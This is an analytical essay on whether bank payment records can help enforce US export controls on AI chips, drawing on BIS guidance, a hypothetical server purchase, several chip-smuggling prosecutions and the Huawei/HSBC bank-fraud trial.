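BIS (Commerce) issued two documents about AI chips on May 13, 2025. One of them, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, gives 11 more warning signs. These include a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls on them began, and a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers. BIS wrote the list for chip exporters, and a bank would struggle to check much of it.

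The other document, BIS (Commerce)'s *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerns Chinese chips and could affect lenders more directly. It presumes that three Huawei Ascend models fall under the prohibition because there is a "high probability" that their designers or manufacturers needed US licenses. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a bank that knowingly finances a data center full of these chips would have trouble arguing that it knew of no violation, unless it could show that the licenses existed.

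A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

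### A new company orders $10 million of servers

Imagine a company called Palm Row Trading, registered in Kuala Lumpur six months ago, with a one-page website. It wants to buy $10 million of servers from an American manufacturer, enough for 22 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips at about $450,000 each. The manufacturer doesn't know Palm Row, so it asks for payment in advance. Palm Row wires the money and puts only an invoice number in the memo.

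| Warning sign | Palm Row's bank | US bank that clears the payment | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company formed after October 2022 | Knows from the account papers | Would have to look it up | Can ask |
| Little presence online | Can check | Can check, probably afterwards | Can check |
| Goods go to a trading company | Knows the type of customer but has no shipping papers | Has only the name | Knows |
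| Goods don't fit the buyer's business | Would have to ask about the goods | Might guess from the manufacturer's name | Knows the goods and can ask about the business |
| No address where the servers will run | Would have to ask | Would have to ask | Can refuse to ship without one |
| Data center lacks power or cooling | Very unlikely to know | Very unlikely to know | Can demand written confirmation or visit |

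Palm Row is new, has almost no online presence and is a trading company, so it shows at least three of the signs. Many honest electronics importers would too. None of the four more serious signs applies, as long as Palm Row answers questions, has a clean name and address, and pays by the expected route. The payment would probably clear within a day.

If the US bank reviewed the payment a month later, Palm Row could send the bank an invoice for ordinary office servers, and the real servers could already be in China. The bank may generally rely on what a customer says unless it has reason to think the statement is false.

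The November 2026 rule improves the bank's chances of catching a violation. Previously, the sale to Malaysia might have been legal. The violation would have come later, when somebody moved the servers to China, which required no payment through an American bank. Now the first shipment needs a license. Either bank can ask to see it before releasing the money, but only if the bank learns that the servers contain advanced chips. BIS (Commerce) won't confirm to a third party that a license exists, so the bank has to get a copy from the customer.

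Palm Row's owners could also set up the company in California and pay the manufacturer from an American account. The payment would then look domestic, and the bank would have little reason to run the live checks for exports. Investigators would have one less record to check, because American companies don't have to report their real owners to FinCEN. That exemption began in March 2025, and a rule of August 2026 made it permanent, according to Morrison Foerster.

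### False alarms and cost

Banks have long complained about the work of filing suspicious activity reports. In 2009 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, recorded their concerns about the resources this takes and how much the reports are used. Export controls make the reporting harder. Crowell & Moring explain that banks will very rarely know enough to classify an item, especially during a live payment. Banks may not even be able to tell which payments involve exports.

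Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a year for electronics traders, and 10 of them are for smuggled chips. If its software flagged nine of those 10 and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, staff would have about 2,000 innocent payments to investigate, or more than 220 false alarms for each smuggling payment it caught. Each alarm takes time to investigate and may delay an honest customer's order.

Regulators reply that banks are uniquely well placed to help. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, has said that "every single one" of America's exports has a related financial transaction, according to the law firm MassPoint PLLC. The agency has also limited what it asks of banks, and does not expect them to check live payments for most warning signs. FinCEN points to a survey of about 1,400 people who search its database. Of these, 91% found the information valuable for detecting or deterring crime,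 though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful. In June 2026 it encouraged banks to share their suspicions with one another, including about sanctions evasion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026).

Regulators have partly accepted the complaint about cost. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in December 2025 that she supported changes that would help law enforcement while reducing unnecessary burdens, especially on small banks, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). The Federal Reserve and other agencies proposed in 2026 to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. A bank that missed a single case like Palm Row would probably not face enforcement under that standard.

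The banks' objection is strong against checking every payment to an electronics firm, but weaker against checking only large payments to the few companies that make AI servers. A bank could ask for an export license or proof of domestic use in each of those cases without hiring many more people. Smugglers would then have more reason to buy through resellers, whose names reveal less about what is being bought, so the resellers' own banks would have to ask for the same documents.

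## What do the chip-smuggling prosecutions show about payment trails?

A Texas company bought AI chips in much the same way as the fictional Palm Row. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant until October 2024, when he began using it to buy Nvidia chips. Its business address was a vacant office suite. It agreed to buy 7,032 GPUs for about $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, so their case is firmer evidence than the others, which still rest on allegations.

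Hao Global had almost no assets. Companies and individuals tied to China paid for the chips with more than $50 million in wire transfers, according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

### The payments, one by one

The Wire China reconstructed the two main deals from court papers. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight GPUs, so the order probably included about 480 chips at $22,500 each. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, but Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user.

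Hsu went to North Carolina on November 12 to inspect the goods, then supplied shipping papers listing them as "Computer Servers". The goods left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

The customer for the second deal was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. On January 15, 2025, it wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.

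Hao Global also received money from two Chinese companies through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, so its bank would often have seen a sender with no obvious link to the real buyer. Fortune Global sent the $1.5 million directly, so that payment is more revealing. The table lists what each bank could probably have learned from it.

| Bank | What it could see | What it would have missed |
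|---|---|---|
| Fortune Global's bank | A logistics company sending $1.5 million to a small Texas company | The order from Lenovo, unless it asked |
| Any US bank that cleared the transfer | The two names, the amount and the memo | Hao Global's history and its payment to Lenovo |
| Hao Global's bank | Money arriving from Hong Kong, and the same sum going to Lenovo two days later | Where the chips would go |
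| Lenovo's bank | A deposit from a customer in Texas | The money from Hong Kong |

Hao Global's own bank was by far the best placed to notice something wrong. A company with no recent business was receiving large sums from abroad and passing them on within days, a pattern banks already look for when they check for money laundering. The bank had good reason to ask questions, but the answers might not have revealed the smuggling. Hsu could have produced a genuine order from Lenovo, a well-known supplier. Buying servers inside the United States was legal, and sending them to Thailand would not have required a license at the time. Lenovo's compliance staff had already asked who would use the chips, and Hsu had lied to them. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork.

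A suspicious activity report about the deposit could have come too late to stop the deposit itself but early enough to stop most of the purchase, provided that someone read it promptly. The deposit was less than 3% of the price, so about $54 million remained to be paid. If Hao Global's bank had become suspicious on January 17 and taken the full 30 days to file, the Treasury would have had the report by February 16, about a week before the first part of the order reached Atlanta.

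### How investigators found the chips

Commerce Department agents detained the first 32 baseboards of the Fortune Global order in Atlanta on February 24, 2025. The shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Hao Global was still able to get GPUs after the seizure. On March 14, it arranged to collect more from Lenovo's distribution center, and they arrived at a New York warehouse the next day.

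The reported breakthrough came from a warehouse. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes a May 10 interview with a representative of an American logistics company. Agents learned that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", an apparently fictitious brand. The agents then removed equipment worth about $30.3 million, some of which had come from a retailer in Massachusetts, not from Hao Global.

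No bank appears in this account as the source of the tip. Banks may still have contributed, because prosecutors normally keep suspicious activity reports out of court papers. Agents were already investigating the network before May 10, and it is unclear what first drew their attention.

Investigators did follow one payment as it happened. The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and one smuggler offered $1 million to get the chips back. The money was to come from a US company, and the smuggler asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the transfer. On May 27, after a team inspected the chips, the money went to a Houston bank account the government had set up. To the payer's bank, the transfer would have looked like one American business paying an invoice from another. The investigators knew its real purpose only because they had negotiated the payment.

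### What the bank records added afterwards

The $1.5 million transfer connects a Hong Kong company to a specific order from Lenovo. Without it, investigators would have had Hsu's paperwork, which named a Thai customer, and a shipment that never got beyond Atlanta. Bank records are good evidence partly because the bank keeps its own dated copy, which smugglers can't rewrite.

People in the network seem to have understood this. According to Fox, some of them discussed in June 2025 how to persuade the Commerce Department to release the detained chips. They considered presenting a Singapore company as the supplier, but worried that investigators would get its records from SWIFT. The alternative was a Colorado shell company, though they thought they might need to build a simple website for it. The website would have removed one of the banks' warning signs at almost no cost. Benlin Yuan, an executive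 whom prosecutors accuse of helping the network, allegedly warned that the dates on the transaction documents would look wrong if his company posed as the customer.

Bank records have gaps too. The shipping papers for several exports to Canada named a different Colorado company as the exporter. Agents visited its address, a shared office, and found nobody who had heard of it. They also found no valid bank account for it, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), so a search for payments in its name would probably have turned up nothing. Fanyue Gong, the man accused of running the relabeling, allegedly paid one of the workers in cash or by check.

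Much of what the arrests prevented may have been the export of chips that had not yet been paid for. Hao Global paid about $53 million for chips, according to Covering Katy News. Investigators believe that about $50 million worth reached China and that they kept another $100 million worth from leaving, according to Click2Houston. That second figure is close to the unpaid part of Hsu's orders, about $108 million. If the chips they stopped were largely unpaid for, most of the money paid went toward chips that reached China.

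### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with smuggling GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never handled any real estate. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group exported 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s.

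The group allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Money sent from China to a Florida real-estate company might have looked like an ordinary property investment. The company's payments to an electronics supplier would have looked much stranger if its bank had compared them with the incoming transfers.

Prosecutors can use transfers that the banks let through to seek longer sentences. US law can treat sending money into the country to promote certain crimes as money laundering, even if the sender earned the money honestly. Each money laundering count usually concerns one transaction and carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a smuggling count. Hon Ning Ho, one of the company's two owners, faces nine of these counts and a conspiracy count. Brian Raymond, who allegedly supplied the chips through an Alabama electronics company, faces seven money laundering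 counts.

### Super Micro

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* gives $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, but that seems to be the value of the orders. UNB reports that, according to the court papers, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

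The Justice Department alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if the company were the buyer. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants also allegedly used fabricated documents and staged equipment to pass audits.

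The orders came from the Southeast Asian company, so the payments to Super Micro presumably did too. A bank would then have seen a business customer paying a well-known supplier. This casts doubt on whether banks could stop smuggling by examining the largest payments. A bank that asked for the contract would have received a real one, and a call to the supplier might have reached someone involved in the scheme.

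### Greg Lui and the Malaysian payments

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

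Earthmade received more than $176 million of the money from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment as reported in *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes both as shipping companies. Fortune Global was also a logistics company. Such firms normally charge for moving other people's goods, so it is odd for one to make a large payment to a server seller. A bank could notice this without knowing anything about chips, although some logistics firms may have honest reasons to buy servers.

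Better documents might not have helped much with one shipment. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that the servers contained controlled GPUs. If the parties had used a letter of credit, a bank could have read that list before paying, but it would also have seen that the servers were going to Malaysia, and the sale needed no license for that destination at the time.

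Prosecutors say an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian official by email in March 2024 that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The Malaysian companies' payments continued for another seven months. The email doesn't prove that any bank or American agency knew about the diversion then, but it suggests that evidence one government holds may not reach the banks that could act on it.

### The Taiwanese indictment

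Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally selling 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The other defendants included Super Micro employees. The servers would be worth about $59 million at $450,000 each, the price of an H200 server, but the newer B300 servers probably cost more. It is unclear how the payments were routed, but a Taiwanese court can hear evidence about sales that might never go through a US bank.

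### Charges and status

The table separates the guilty pleas from the allegations. The details of the Hao Global prosecution come mainly from the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. It is unclear what prompted the investigations in the last four rows.

| Case | Goods | Known payments | Charges | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
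| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | More than $50 million from China | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Both pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025; Hsu's sentencing was due in February 2026 |
| Gong and Yuan | About $30.3 million detained in New Jersey | $1 million ransom | Gong: conspiracy to smuggle; Yuan: conspiracy to violate export controls | Both pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in early 2026 |
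| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; two shipments stopped | $3.89 million from China | Export violations, smuggling and money laundering, varying by defendant | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Presumably from the Southeast Asian company | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to defraud the United States | Three people charged in March 2026; Chang was then at large |
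| Taiwanese case | 130 B300 servers | Unclear | Illegal sale of AI servers to Chinese customers | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | More than $176 million from Malaysia | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Arrested on October 1, 2026 |

None of these accounts describes a bank refusing a payment for the chips. In the known cases where law enforcement stopped a delivery, it intercepted the goods.

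### Schemes that never reach court

Prosecutions are a biased sample of smuggling because they include only detected schemes. The Hao Global network brought its chips through American warehouses, where agents could interview staff and open boxes. If a Chinese buyer pays a Malaysian reseller in yuan for servers that are already in Malaysia, no American bank handles the payment and the servers don't pass through an American warehouse. The known cases probably make smuggling look more dependent on dollars, and easier to trace, than it is.

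The court records are also biased in the other direction. If a bank closes a suspicious customer's account and the deal collapses, there may be nothing to prosecute, and the bank's success would not appear in the records. The absence of a blocked payment in these cases therefore can't prove that banks never block any.

The cases also give only a rough idea of how much smuggling there is. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds up the four American cases, but the total includes all $160 million of Hao Global's chips, most of which never reached China, and for Janford Realtor it counts the wire transfers instead of the chips.

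A better comparison uses only the goods that allegedly reached Chinese buyers. These were worth about $50 million for Hao Global, $510 million for Super Micro, $300 million for Lui and perhaps $59 million for the Taiwanese case. Janford's 400 chips add about $3 million, based on agents' valuation of similar A100s detained in the Hao Global investigation. The total is about $920 million, or 3% of the $30 billion cost of hardware for a one-gigawatt data center.

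Nobody knows what share of the trade this represents. If prosecutors had found half of it, the total would be about $1.8 billion, or 6% of the hardware for such a center. If they had found a tenth, it would be about $9.2 billion, or nearly a third. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, calls smuggling of the most advanced chips "widespread", according to CyberScoop. He also notes that a single shipment of them has cost more than the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's BIS.

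Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hao Global's probably can't supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need. He thinks smaller quantities could still serve research institutions or military users. Nvidia disputes the military use and says that building data centers from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense.

Warehouse staff can sometimes see Nvidia's name on the chips before they leave the country. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sees the warehouse tip as a reason to support a bill in Congress that would encourage people to report export violations. He says BIS should ideally be able to pay those people a share of the penalty.

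## What did the Huawei and HSBC case show about bank records as evidence?

In the chip-smuggling cases, bank records mostly helped prosecutors after agents had found the goods. They mattered more in the criminal case against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. On November 24, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn found Huawei guilty of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, among other crimes. The case also covered trade secrets. The bank charges depended largely on what Huawei's finance chief had told a banker in 2013.

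### Huawei's company in Iran

Skycom was a Hong Kong company that worked mainly in Iran. In February 2007 it belonged to a Huawei subsidiary called Hua Ying. That November, Hua Ying transferred its Skycom shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled. Meng Wanzhou, later Huawei's chief financial officer, was Hua Ying's secretary at the time and sat on Skycom's board from February 2008 to April 2009.

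In 2021, Meng accepted as accurate a statement that Huawei employees filled Skycom's board, a Huawei employee ran its business in Iran, and Huawei made all its significant decisions (U.S. Department of Justice, *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*). An engineer born in Tehran told the jury that he had worked for Huawei, though Skycom was technically his employer (Law360, *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*).

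Skycom needed more engineers, so Huawei employees hired them through a British staffing company. Between 2010 and 2014, Huawei paid that company at least $7.5 million from Skycom's accounts in Asia, in about 80 dollar payments that cleared through the United States. The payments averaged about $94,000, close to the average in the TransTel case. A clearing bank would have seen a Hong Kong company making ordinary payments to a British staffing company.

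One bank cleared about $100 million of Skycom's dollar payments in those years. The Justice Department didn't name the bank, but Reuters identified it as HSBC, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meng's statement says only that "at least some" of the $100 million supported work in Iran. The payments for engineers made up 7.5% of the total. Even with a complete list of transfers, prosecutors needed contracts and witnesses to connect the money to Iran.

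### The Reuters reports and the Hong Kong meeting

The banks learned about Skycom from the news. In December 2012, Reuters reported that Skycom had offered in 2010 to sell at least €1.3 million worth of embargoed Hewlett-Packard computer equipment to Iran's largest mobile-phone operator. Huawei told Reuters that Skycom was one of its "major local partners". In January 2013, Reuters reported that Meng had served on Skycom's board.

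HSBC and other banks asked Huawei to explain. Huawei employees replied that Skycom was just a local partner and had not used its accounts at those banks for business connected to Iran. Huawei also asked to meet a senior HSBC executive. At the meeting in Hong Kong on August 22, 2013, Meng gave a PowerPoint presentation in Chinese and said she was using an interpreter to be precise. HSBC asked for an English version, and in September she had a paper copy delivered to the executive.

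The presentation gave prosecutors a written record of what Huawei had told the bank. The table compares three of Meng's statements with what she later admitted.

| What Meng told HSBC | What she admitted in 2021 | Evidence beyond her own word |
|---|---|---|
| Skycom was a "business partner" and a third party | Huawei controlled Skycom, and Skycom's employees were really Huawei's | A Huawei document from August 2012 that listed Skycom among its subsidiaries |
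| Huawei had sold all its shares in Skycom | The shares had gone to another company that Huawei controlled | The transfer from Hua Ying to Canicula |
| Huawei strictly complied with sanctions in Iran | Huawei had caused banks to provide services that the sanctions prohibited | Skycom's dollar payments, including those to the staffing company |

The first two lies were about ownership. HSBC's payment records couldn't have exposed them, so prosecutors needed company records. The bank mainly helped show what Huawei had said, to whom and when, and how the money moved.

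HSBC and the other banks kept Huawei as a customer. By then HSBC could see the problem, because the press had named Skycom and the bank held Skycom's accounts. HSBC could have closed those accounts, but it accepted Huawei's explanation.

### How HSBC's records reached prosecutors

In December 2012, the same month as the first Reuters report, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion over its failure to stop money laundering and its handling of payments linked to Iran and other sanctioned countries. American prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if HSBC met certain terms, including letting an independent monitor inspect its controls.

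The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2018 that the monitor had flagged suspicious transactions in Huawei's accounts to prosecutors. Reuters reported in February 2019 that HSBC had also begun its own review of the Huawei relationship in late 2016 and presented the findings to the Justice Department in 2017. The bank had a strong reason to be thorough because prosecutors could still revive the charges against it.

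Few banks have a monitor, so it would be hard to get evidence this way again. It also harmed HSBC, which earns much of its profit in Hong Kong. Chinese state media accused the bank in 2020 of framing Huawei. HSBC denied it and said it had only given the Justice Department facts in response to requests.

### Meng's arrest and the two Canadians

US prosecutors charged Huawei and Meng in secret in 2018. That December, Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver's airport at the request of the United States. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and accused them of endangering national security. Beijing denied any connection to Meng's arrest, but few people in Canada believed it.

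Meng fought extradition for almost three years. In September 2021, she reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if she kept to its terms. She pleaded not guilty but accepted a four-page statement of facts, and the United States withdrew its extradition request. She flew home the same day China released Kovrig and Spavor, whom it had detained for more than 1,000 days.

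The agreement that ended the case against Meng also strengthened the case against Huawei. In June 2026, Judge Ann Donnelly ruled that prosecutors could use Meng's admissions against the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei CFO Meng’s admissions can be used against company at criminal trial* (2026). Huawei had argued that this would violate its own right to remain silent. Donnelly replied that Meng was its chief financial officer then and still is, that her statements concerned her work, and that Huawei had adopted them. A former FBI agent later read the statement to the jury, according to MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*.

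### Why lying to a bank can be a sanctions case

The prosecution's theory works like this:

1. US sanctions forbid the export of financial services to Iran. A bank that clears dollars for a business in Iran may break the law without knowing it.
2. The bank therefore asks its customer about any business there.
3. The customer gives a false answer that could affect the bank's decision. Lawyers call such a statement *material*.
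4. The bank keeps the account open and goes on providing services that it might otherwise have refused. The customer has obtained them by deception, which prosecutors can charge as bank fraud. If the scheme used international emails, calls or transfers, they can add wire fraud.
5. The payments can also be sanctions violations, because the customer has caused banks to provide the forbidden services, as in the TransTel case.

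The fraud charge simplifies what prosecutors have to prove. They need to show that the customer knowingly made a false statement to the bank, and that the truth would have mattered to the bank. They can do this with presentations, emails, company records and testimony from bankers, without any witness or document from Iran. They don't have to show that a particular server reached Tehran or explain to a jury what it could do.

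Prosecutors also have ten years to charge bank fraud, while the limit for sanctions violations was five until Congress doubled it in 2024. They could have brought a bank fraud charge based on the August 2013 meeting as late as August 2023.

One legal objection to the theory is that HSBC was paid for its services and may have lost nothing. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information needed for an economic decision is not enough for wire fraud, because the law protects only traditional property. Huawei's lawyers soon said they would use the decision to seek dismissal of the wire fraud charges, according to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*. But *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) later helped the prosecution. In that case, the court held that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can be guilty of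 wire fraud even without intending to cause a loss.

In July 2025, Donnelly refused to dismiss the indictment and called Huawei's arguments premature, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025). An appeals court could still have to decide whether a bank's services count as property in this case, and its ruling would affect any future case that relies on the same theory.

### What the bankers said

Jury selection began on September 8, 2026. A former HSBC executive testified that Meng's assurances in 2013 led him to think Huawei's business in Iran was aboveboard (Law360, *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*). Senior bankers also said that HSBC and Standard Chartered, another British bank, kept Huawei as a client after the company denied the press reports about Iran (MLex, *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*).

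Two witnesses from the French bank BNP Paribas explained how such a decision is made. The fullest account of their testimony is *華為案續審3證人出庭作證* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily). Romain Brante, who had handled Huawei's European business, said the company told the bank twice in 2013 that it had limited its work in Iran and followed international sanctions.

Pierre Gourain, who ran HSBC's global sanctions advice from 2016 to 2018, said the bank reviewed each client every one to five years, depending on the risk. He said a press report that a client had violated sanctions would trigger an extra review, and the client's relationship manager would ask the client about it. In a 2014 review, Huawei wrote on the bank's standard questionnaire that it complied with American and European rules and that Iran provided only a tiny share of its revenue.

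BNP Paribas had good reason to be careful in 2014, when it pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Yet its review of Huawei relied mainly on material from Huawei, as the defense pointed out. Asking customers to fill in a questionnaire rarely stops a dishonest one, but it creates a signed answer that prosecutors can use years later.

The jury also heard days of testimony about what Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial* called the money trail from Skycom, "or lack thereof". One of Huawei's defenses began to emerge during this testimony. The prosecution rested on October 28. Some of its witnesses had testified in closed court, so the public record of the evidence is incomplete. Huawei then called one of its directors, who agreed under cross-examination that a company can't have a culture of compliance if its most senior executives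 lie (Lee, 2026, in *Turning Point?*).

### The defense that the banks knew

Huawei's lawyers argued that nobody had deceived the banks. According to Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*, they showed the jury many documents suggesting that HSBC, Standard Chartered and others were well aware of Huawei's dealings in Iran. BNP Paribas witnesses had also told the lawyers that Huawei voluntarily disclosed its business in six sanctioned countries to the bank. The bank's 2014 guidance set no limit on the share of a client's revenue from such countries, and it kept working with Huawei afterwards.

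This defense has some force, because it is hard to say that a false statement tricked a bank that already knows the truth. Huawei had publicly acknowledged doing business in Iran, so the banks can't have been surprised that it did. They also earned fees from a very large client and may not have wanted to ask harder questions.

A bank could know that Huawei worked in Iran without knowing that Huawei owned Skycom. The difference mattered because Skycom held accounts at HSBC and was making dollar payments through the United States. Huawei could say the payments were another company's if Skycom was an independent partner, but if Huawei owned Skycom, HSBC was serving Huawei's own operation in Iran. Arguing that the banks were careless would not have helped Huawei much, because American fraud law generally protects careless victims too.

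In his closing argument, the defense lawyer Brian Heberlig said that prosecutors "began with guilt and worked backwards". He argued that Huawei had grown through engineering and investment, and that prosecutors had focused partly on a few employees whom the company later fired (ABC News' *In closings, Chinese tech giant Huawei is cast by prosecutors* (2026)). The argument about fired employees was harder to make about the bank charges, because Meng still had her job.

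### The verdict

The jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions cover bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations, money laundering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud* (2026). Jurors acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy. The racketeering charge was the broadest accusation, that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise, according to Frank's *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (2026).

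Jurors gave no reasons, so it is impossible to know how much weight they gave the payment records, the presentation or Meng's admissions. The admissions were probably very important. Few defendants' finance chiefs sign a statement describing the fraud, so prosecutors in another case might not have one.

Huawei expects to appeal. The judge has set sentencing for September 14, 2027, according to 星島日報's *華為在美被裁定10項罪名成立 明年9月判刑* (2026). Prosecutors have said they would seek forfeiture of what Huawei gained from its crimes. Before the trial, Todd Haugh, a business law professor at Indiana University, told Reuters that the penalty for a conviction on all counts could range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. He expected a big fight over how much the company had benefited. Huawei's revenue in 2025 was about $126 billion, so a $1 billion penalty would equal about three days of sales.

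### Could the case be a model for enforcing technology limits?

The evidence persuaded a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but more than 13 years passed between Meng's presentation and the verdict. Prosecutors took five years to bring charges, the extradition fight lasted almost three more, and the trial began five years after that fight ended.

Some of that delay was specific to Huawei, which had the money and the motive to contest everything. Its smaller Chinese rival ZTE admitted guilt over shipments of American technology to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million, according to The Global Legal Post's *Chinese telecom giant ZTE pleads guilty to Iran sanction violations*. But even that investigation took five years. An AI developer can finish a training run in months, so a prosecution as slow as either of these could punish a developer for a forbidden run but not prevent it.

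The threat of prosecution could still deter people, especially executives who travel. Meng's arrest probably frightened other finance chiefs more than a fine would have. But after Canada arrested her at the request of the United States, under their extradition treaty, China detained two Canadians for almost three years. Another government might therefore hesitate to arrest a Chinese AI executive on similar charges.

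In May 2019, four months after prosecutors made the charges public, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing its alleged crimes. The listing didn't require a conviction, so the evidence was useful more than seven years before the verdict. Bank records may be more useful for enforcing limits on AI in this way than at trial, because officials could use them to justify a quick restriction on chips or cloud services and leave any prosecution for later.

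Huawei has become the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips despite the prosecution and the export controls. Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects the verdict to make Beijing more determined to support the company (Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). The American measures may well have slowed Huawei, but it is hard to say how it would have done without them, and the criminal case was never designed to stop it from making chips.

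### Would a company that avoids Western banks leave such records?

Huawei needed international banks because it operated in about 170 countries and received and paid dollars in many of them. An AI developer that borrows abroad to build a data center would be in a similar position. Its lenders would normally ask it to promise in writing that it complies with sanctions and export controls. If that promise was false, prosecutors could use the theory they used against Huawei. If the lender was a private investment fund, they would probably have to charge wire fraud, because the bank fraud law covers only certain kinds of financial institution.

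A bank fraud charge of this kind depends on the bank having asked the customer the right question. The known charges in the recent chip-smuggling cases don't include bank fraud, perhaps because the banks never asked what the money was for. Hsu's known lies about who would use the chips were to Lenovo, not to a bank. If regulators wanted bank fraud law to help enforce a limit on AI computing, they could require banks to ask large customers how many chips they were buying and where the chips would run. This would add some paperwork for honest customers, but anyone hiding a purchase would have to either disclose it or commit another crime by lying to the bank.

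A developer that buys Chinese chips through a Chinese bank, in yuan, would avoid most of this. The bank would still have a record of the payment, but American investigators would struggle to get it. US law lets them demand records from foreign banks that have correspondent accounts in the United States. In 2019, an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korea. Congress widened this power in 2020, but it still doesn't cover banks without US correspondent accounts.

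Such a bank would also have little reason to ask a customer about US sanctions. The developer could then pay for its computing without lying to a banker, and prosecutors would have no bank fraud to charge. Investigators would need other evidence, such as satellite images, informants or leaked documents like those behind many press investigations.

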